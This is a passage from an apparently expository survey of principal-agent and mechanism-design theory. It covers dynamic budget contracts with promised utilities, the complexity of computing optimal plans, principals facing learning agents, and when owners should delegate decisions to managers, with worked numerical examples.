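In the first year, she chooses a promise w_G after a good report and w_P after a poor one, along with the budgets. If she wants to give every good project a large budget and every poor one a small budget, a manager with a poor project will be honest only if

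2 + w_P ≥ 3 + w_G.

The promise after a good report must therefore be at least 1 lower than the promise after a poor one. She sets w_P = 2.33 and w_G = 1.33. In the second year, she uses the usual plan if the report was poor. If it was good, she uses that plan with probability 4/7 and gives no budget with probability 3/7.

| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one-year plan, used twice | 3.83 | 3.83 | 7.67 |
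| Promises that depend on the first report | 5.5 | 3.01 | 8.51 |
| Owner knows the quality and controls spending | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

The prices from section 4 show why this earns the owner more. Relaxing the first year's honesty constraint by 1 is worth 5/3 to her, while promising 1 less after a good report costs her 1.64 if the report is good, or 0.82 on average. The same prices prove that no other plan earns more than 8.51. But she has to keep her promise, even though after a good report both she and the manager would gain if she dropped it and used the usual plan for certain.

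Doepke and Townsend's "promises about the future" were promised utilities, which recent papers also use in other settings. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) applies them to a risk-averse agent whose hidden effort continuously affects output. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) describes a method in which the planner chooses future values for both parties from those that some continuation of the plan can deliver.

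One number is enough in the budget example because the second project's quality does not depend on the first's. If a poor project stayed poor, the same second-year plan would be worth 2.67 to a manager with a good project and 2 to one with a poor project. The owner would then need a separate promise for each type. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) allows for agents whose current type does not summarise everything they have privately learned, and adds conditions for the results that need a simpler summary.

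### Computing the best plan

A problem with several agents can be written as a game tree, with a branch for every action and chance event. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, add the mediator to the tree as another player and find her best honest and obedient plan with a linear program whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. The program stays small because each incentive constraint involves only one cheating agent, so the program doesn't need to specify what the mediator does after two agents have cheated.

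The mediator must remember everything the agents tell her, because the problem becomes NP-hard in general if she remembers only her conversation with the agent she is advising. When she remembers everything, the unknowns can be the probabilities of whole sequences of recommendations, and the constraints are linear in these probabilities. A mediator who forgets has to act the same way after histories she cannot tell apart, so the constraints again contain products of unknowns. As with lotteries over contracts in section 6, giving the designer more freedom makes her problem easier to solve. The program is even smaller if agents can stay silent but cannot lie, for example because they have to show documents.

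The tree itself can be too large to work with. With two qualities, three budgets and two actions, the budget example can unfold in 12 ways over one year and in about 62 billion ways over ten. In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) describe such a problem more compactly, using a *state* that changes from step to step. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the two parties' actions. Each party may see things that the other does not.

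In general, finding the principal's best plan is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even if the principal sees everything, as long as the agent does not. The problem becomes manageable if both parties learn at the end of each step what happened in it. In the two-year example, the owner would then see whether the manager had lied or diverted money. She could promise him 2.33 in the second year if he had been honest and nothing if he hadn't. She would earn 5.5 in the first year and the usual 3.83 in the second, and would never have to carry out the threat.

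Under this condition, Gan and colleagues work backwards from the last step. For each state and pair of actions, they compute the set of payoffs the two parties can get from then on. The curve W is the upper edge of such a set. At each step, the principal chooses an action to recommend to the agent, her own action and a point in the next set, as the owner chose w_G and w_P. Multiplying each future payoff by its probability, as in section 5, makes the constraints linear.

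The method gets within any chosen distance ε of the principal's best payoff, in time polynomial in the number of steps, the size of the model and 1/ε. The agent's incentive constraints hold exactly. A full list of instructions would still be exponentially long, so the principal works out each step as she reaches it. Her plan must take past events into account. According to Gan and colleagues, earlier work on a related problem with no final step found that the best plan without memory is hard even to approximate, unless the agent is short-sighted.

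### An agent who learns from experience

All these methods assume that the agent understands the principal's plan and responds perfectly. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, replace him with an agent who follows a learning algorithm over T rounds. In each round, he chooses how to respond to each signal based on past results. The principal then chooses her strategy without having committed to one beforehand, and she may know exactly how he will respond. The agent has no private information, so the model covers moral hazard and persuasion but not adverse selection.

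They compare her average payoff with U*, what she would get if she could commit and he responded perfectly. How close the two are depends on how well he learns. His *regret* is how much more he could have earned in total by using one fixed response to each signal. His *swap regret* is how much more he could have earned in total if, for each signal, he could swap each action for another every time he took it after that signal. A good algorithm keeps regret, and ideally swap regret too, small relative to T.

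The difference matters for a worker facing the three actions from section 2, which cost him 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. Her best fixed contract pays 3 for the top result and earns her an average of 3.5 a day. Suppose he ignores the announced terms and takes whichever action would have earned him the most so far. For 600 days she pays slightly more than 3 for the top result, and he takes the hardest action. Then she stops paying. He soon switches to the middle action and works unpaid for about 300 days, because that action would still have earned him the most so far. Over the whole period, she averages 3.67 a day.

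Over the 900 days the worker earns about zero, and he would not have earned more by taking any single action every day, so he has almost no regret. But his swap regret is about 300, because he would have earned that much more by being idle whenever he took the middle action. Lin and Chen prove that in some persuasion problems a principal can do significantly better than U* against agents who learn this way.

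If R is a bound on the agent's total regret and S is a bound on his total swap regret, their main results are as follows:

- The principal can get at least U* minus an amount of order √(R/T). She only has to know R and use one suitable strategy in every round.
- She cannot get more than U* plus an amount of order S/T, even if she knows the agent's algorithm and changes her strategy in every round.
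- In some problems, an agent with low swap regret can hold her to U* minus an amount of order √(S/T), whatever she does.

The principal's possible loss is larger than her possible gain because agent mistakes that are small on average can still hurt her a lot. Suppose the agent's average loss is 0.01. He might choose an action that is worse for him by 0.1 one time in ten, and each of those choices could lower her payoff by 1, for an average loss of 0.1. Known algorithms have swap regret that grows like √T over T rounds. If the relationship lasts 100 times as long, the bound on her gain therefore shrinks by a factor of 10, but the bound on her loss shrinks only by a factor of about 3.

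Commitment therefore matters much less against such an agent. He learns from experience what the principal does, so she can make a strategy believable by repeating it. The upper limit fails if he has private information, as in an auction, because she can then sometimes exploit him even if he has low swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that games with private information or several moves need stronger conditions on the algorithm, and that her advantage can take a very long time to disappear even in simpler games. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) describes research on auctions, contracts and games with private information in which the principal's total gain over the commitment benchmark often grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

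## When the principal should leave the decision to the agent

Owners of large firms leave most decisions to other people, but the theory so far gives them no reason to. In *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997) credit Myerson's 1982 article with showing that a fully centralised organisation, where everyone reports to the centre and takes instructions from it, does at least as well as any other. They thought this result had held back the study of how organisations work.

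The argument applies the revelation principle to a firm in which managers make decisions, hire suppliers and instruct staff. The owner can do equally well alone if four premises hold:

1. Everyone can tell her everything they know, at no cost.
2. She can work out what each manager would have decided, and write a contract that covers every combination of reports.
3. She can bind herself to act on the reports as promised.
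4. The agents make no secret deals with each other.

She can then take or recommend the decisions that the managers would have made, provided the agents play the honest equilibrium.

The argument shows only that delegation is never better, so it may be equally good. Delegation can be strictly better only if one of the premises fails. The survey *Can the Theory of Incentives Explain Decentralization?* finds that any one of three failures is enough in its model: limits on communication, collusion, or contracts that the parties can renegotiate.

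### Two meanings of delegation

Myerson's model separates the principal's enforceable decisions, D₀, from the agent's private ones, Dᵢ, although people call leaving either to the agent "delegation". An advertising budget belongs to D₀, so an owner who lets her manager set it hands over a decision she could have made herself. How honestly he spends the money belongs to Dᵢ. She could never have controlled that, so she may hand over nothing by relying on him.

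When the owner hands over an enforceable decision, she can limit the manager to a permitted set of choices. This is a mechanism in which his report is his choice and she commits to carrying it out. With one agent, she does no worse this way than by deciding herself, as Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. Instead of asking for the manager's type and responding with a decision, she can list all her possible responses and let him pick one. In the budget example, she can get the same 3.83 as under her best plan with visible budgets by letting him choose between a small budget and a two-in-three chance of a large one.

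The principal cannot limit the agent's private decision in this way and can only make obedience attractive. In the budget example, the most she can expect falls from 5.5 to 4 because she cannot prevent diversion.

What she can guarantee when she never observes the spending depends on what she knows about the manager:

- If she knows his payoffs and the prior, she can guarantee almost 4 by concealing the budget and making a large one slightly less likely than a small one, so that he strictly prefers to be honest and obedient.
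- If she knows his payoffs but not how common good projects are, the same plan still works. It brings her almost 7 from a good project and 1 from a poor one, so she can count on 1.
- If she knows nothing about his payoffs, he might divert any budget. She can guarantee only 0, by giving him none.

### When reports and contracts must be short

Melumad and colleagues drop the second premise by supposing that a contract can cover only a limited number of contingencies. They compare an arrangement in which the principal contracts with two agents directly with one in which she contracts with only one of them, the manager, who then contracts with the other.

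In their example, either of two suppliers can make a part that the owner must have. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only he knows it. If the owner can write any contract, she can do no better than hold an auction in which the supplier with the lower cost wins and she pays him the other supplier's cost, which is 2/3 on average.

Now suppose that each supplier can send only one of two messages. The owner's best plan is to ask supplier 1 first whether his cost is below 0.5. If he says yes, she offers supplier 2 the job for 0.25. If he says no, she offers it for 0.75. If supplier 2 refuses, supplier 1 makes the part and receives 0.67 if he said yes or 1 if he said no. The owner's average cost rises to 0.688 because the job sometimes goes to the more expensive supplier.

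Alternatively, she can make supplier 1 responsible for delivery and let him subcontract. He knows his own cost exactly, so he can adjust his offer to supplier 2 to match it, which Melumad and colleagues call the *flexibility gain*. But he also wants to buy cheaply, which causes what they call the *control loss*. If making the part himself would cost him 0.8, his most profitable offer is half of that, 0.4, although the owner would want him to offer 0.8.

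The owner can counteract it by offering him two contracts that tax him when he makes the part himself. One pays 0.734 for delivery, less 0.25 if he makes the part, and the other pays 0.984, less 0.75 if he makes it. He takes the first if his cost is below 0.5 and the second otherwise. With a cost of 0.8, he now saves 1.55 by subcontracting, so he offers 0.775, close to what she wants.

| Arrangement | Supplier 2's price when supplier 1's cost is 0.8 | Owner's average cost |
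|---|---|---|
| Owner decides, unlimited reports | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| Supplier 1 subcontracts, owner sees who made the part | 0.775 | 0.672 |
| Owner decides, two possible reports each | 0.75 | 0.688 |
| Supplier 1 subcontracts, owner sees only the delivery | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The first row gives the highest cost at which supplier 2 would win the auction. In the second row, the owner does better to delegate because she can see who made the part. In the last row, she can't tax him for doing the work himself, so the control loss outweighs the flexibility gain and she does better to keep control.

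Melumad and colleagues prove that, whatever the limit on contingencies, delegation does at least as well as centralised contracting if the principal can observe the manager's own contribution. In the centralised contracts they consider, each agent reports once, in turn. Delegation is strictly better if hearing from the second agent is useful and any change in his work requires a change in the manager's. With a single agent, letting him choose his output helps if only his messages are limited, because he can choose from many more levels than he could report. Delegation makes no difference if the number of contingencies is limited, because the contract can then permit only a few levels of output.

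The gain from delegation can be small. In the supplier example, delegation helps the owner as much as doubling the number of reports supplier 1 can make. With ten possible reports, delegation saves the owner less than 0.001.

With unlimited contracts, delegation can at best match the centralised optimum. Mookherjee gives three conditions under which it does so:

- The manager commits to his contract before he communicates with the subcontractor.
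- The principal observes her gross benefit and either the manager's own contribution or what he pays the subcontractor.
- The manager is risk-neutral and able to bear losses.

In the example, the owner would ask supplier 1 for his exact cost and set the tax equal to it, and supplier 1 would then offer supplier 2 that price, as the owner wants. The third condition is demanding even in the version with two contracts. If supplier 1's cost is 1, he offers supplier 2 the job at 0.875, and if supplier 2 refuses, supplier 1 makes the part himself at a loss of 0.77. Mookherjee therefore thinks the result suits large contractors in defence or health care better than salaried managers.

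Dropping the fourth premise doesn't clearly favour either arrangement. Bidders in a centralised auction can agree to overstate their costs. If an owner in effect subsidises subcontracting, the manager can overpay the subcontractor in return for a kickback. In an earlier survey, *Decentralization, Hierarchies and Incentives* (2005), Mookherjee complained that the theory explained the drawbacks of delegation better than its benefits. He suspected that the main benefit was dividing the work of processing information, which nobody had yet combined with incentives.

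### When the principal cannot pay

In the supplier example, the principal relies largely on money to influence the agent. Without it, she can influence an informed agent only by choosing which decisions to allow. Holmström posed this problem in 1977. The principal fixes a set of permitted decisions, and the agent chooses from it.

In the standard case, the right decision for the owner is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager knows θ and wants θ + β, where β is a constant bias between 0 and 1/2. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and his or her ideal. For example, the manager might run advertising and always want to spend slightly too much. If the owner could charge the manager 2β for each unit he spent, he would choose θ.

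Since she can't charge him, she sets a cap c. He chooses θ + β until that reaches the cap, which happens when θ equals k = c − β, and he chooses c for every higher θ. Her expected loss is

L = β²k + ∫ₖ¹ (k + β − θ)² dθ = β²k + [β³ + (1 − k − β)³]/3.

The derivative with respect to k is β² − (1 − k − β)². It is negative until k reaches 1 − 2β and positive from there to 1, so the best cap is

c = 1 − β,

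and her expected loss is β² − (4/3)β³. When the cap binds, θ lies between 1 − 2β and 1 and averages 1 − β. The cap is therefore the decision she would choose herself if she knew only that θ was in that range.

A floor would be useless, because the manager already chooses too high. A gap in the middle would hurt her. If she forbade a range of width w, then in states where he would have chosen inside it, he would move to the nearer edge, sometimes up and sometimes down. His average error over those states would still be β, but her average loss would rise from β² to β² + w²/12. Holmström proved that no permitted set does better than the interval. Lotteries don't help either, unlike in the budget example. According to Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, Kováč and Mylovanov found conditions under which lotteries bring no gain, and this case satisfies them.

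The table compares the owner's expected losses.

| Bias β | She decides alone | She listens, then decides | He decides freely | He decides up to a cap of 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

If she could commit to a rule, she could ask the manager for θ, make the decision he would have chosen under the cap, and do equally well. If she can't commit, as in the third column, she uses whatever he tells her to correct for his bias, so he tells her little. With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly say only whether θ is above or below 0.3, and with a bias of 0.25 or more he can say nothing useful. Handing over the decision prevents her from using his information against him, but if his bias is 0.4, she should hand it over only with a cap.

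In Ball and Gao's version of this problem, the manager doesn't know θ at first, and the owner cannot see how hard he tries to learn it. If his bias is small, the best permitted set has a cap and also a gap around the decision he would choose if he learned nothing. Suppose the bias is 0.1. An uninformed manager would choose 0.6, while the owner would prefer 0.5. If she forbids everything between 0.5 and slightly more than 0.7, an uninformed manager will choose 0.5. That is better for her and worse for him, so he has more reason to investigate.

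If the manager were unbiased, he and the principal would both want 0.5 when he had learned nothing, so any gap that punished him would also hurt her. Ball and Gao show that, for a range of effort costs, she therefore prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one. In Holmström's problem, where the manager is already informed, she always wants as little bias as possible.

### Formal and real authority

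The third premise, commitment, fails when nobody can describe the possible decisions in advance. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a principal and an agent who must choose among projects that neither yet understands, so a contract can specify only who will decide. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. A board that approves whatever its executives propose has only formal authority.

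In a simplified numerical example of their model, the owner's favourite project is worth 100 to her and 2 to the manager. His favourite is worth 90 to her and 10 to him. Some other projects are disastrous, so neither will choose a project without information. The owner knows the projects from experience with probability E. The manager can learn about them with probability e at a cost of 5e², and he does not respond to money.

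If the owner keeps formal authority, she chooses her favourite when she is informed. When she is uninformed, she approves whatever the manager proposes, since 90 is better than nothing. His research matters only when she is uninformed, so success raises his expected payoff by 10(1 − E), and he chooses e = 1 − E. If the manager has formal authority, she can't overrule him, so success raises his expected payoff from 2E to 10, and he chooses e = 1 − 0.2E.

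| Owner's chance of being informed | Manager's chance if she keeps authority | Manager's chance if she delegates | Owner's payoff if she keeps authority | Owner's payoff if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 72.5 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 90.9 | 90 |

Delegation lowers the owner's payoff by 10 whenever she and the manager are both informed, but it makes the manager more willing to investigate. The owner gains from delegating unless she is already very well informed. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of the activities they know best.

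The fourth column also shows that an owner who keeps formal authority can lose by knowing more. Her payoff falls from 77.6 to 72.5 as her chance of being informed rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because the manager expects her to overrule him and stops trying. An owner with too many subordinates to supervise may therefore get better proposals from them. A manager without authority also has a reason to hide anything that would help the owner investigate. In the middle row, he gets 2 for certain if she becomes informed, but has an even chance of 10 if she doesn't.

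Delegation in this model doesn't depend entirely on incomplete contracts. In an earlier version, Aghion and Tirole let the parties describe the projects in advance, without knowing which were good. If the agent did not respond to money, then under weak assumptions the best contract still only assigned authority, possibly at random.

A more serious objection is that the owner may be unable to give formal authority away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that she can always overturn a manager's decision, so she can delegate only informally. On this view, the table's figures for delegation apply only if the manager trusts her not to intervene. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an owner who deals with the same managers repeatedly can earn that trust by overruling them only when the stakes are high.

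### Two managers who have to coordinate

A headquarters with several divisions has another reason to limit discretion, since each division's choice affects how well the whole fits together. In Gan, Hu and Weng (2022), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, each of two managers wants only to match his own decision to local conditions. If the decisions are a₁ and a₂ and the local conditions are s₁ and s₂, headquarters loses

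λ₀(a₁ − a₂)² + λ₁(a₁ − s₁)² + λ₂(a₂ − s₂)².

The principal can't use payments, and the weight λ₀ measures how much it cares about coordination. It asks each manager about his conditions, then gives him an interval of permitted decisions that depends on what the other manager reported. Neither manager has a reason to lie, because his report changes only the other's interval, which he doesn't care about.

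Suppose the conditions are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If manager 2 could choose freely and reported s₂, the best interval for manager 1 would run from

2λ₀s₂/(2λ₀ + λ₁) to (2λ₀s₂ + λ₁)/(2λ₀ + λ₁).

With equal weights and a report of 0.6, the formula gives a range from 0.4 to 0.73. But manager 2 can't choose freely either, so a very low or very high report overstates how extreme his decision will be. Gan, Hu and Weng prove that headquarters only has to correct the formula at the ends. With equal weights, the floor should never be above 0.4, nor the cap below 0.6.

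For example, suppose manager 1's conditions are 0.9 and manager 2's are 0.1. Manager 1 may choose anything from 0.07 to 0.6 and chooses 0.6, while manager 2 may choose anything from 0.4 to 0.93 and chooses 0.4. With each weight equal to 1, headquarters loses 0.22. It would lose 0.64 if both managers chose freely and 0.213 if it knew the conditions and made both decisions itself. If coordination matters more, both managers get less discretion. If one division matters more, its manager gets more discretion and the other gets less.

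The result covers rules that use no lotteries and make honesty each manager's best choice whatever the other reports. It remains open whether headquarters could do better with lotteries, or with rules that rely on what each manager believes about the other. The scheme also assumes that the managers don't care about coordination themselves.

The managers can defeat the scheme by agreeing to lie for each other. In the example, manager 1 reports 0, which lets manager 2 choose 0.1, and manager 2 reports 1, which lets manager 1 choose 0.9. Both get exactly what they want, and headquarters loses 0.64. Headquarters can prevent this by collecting the same reports and making each decision itself, choosing what the manager would have chosen if his report were true. The same two lies would then produce decisions of 0.4 for manager 1 and 0.6 for manager 2, which is worse for both than telling the truth.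 Gan, Hu and Weng prove that under this centralised version no joint lie can help one manager without hurting the other.
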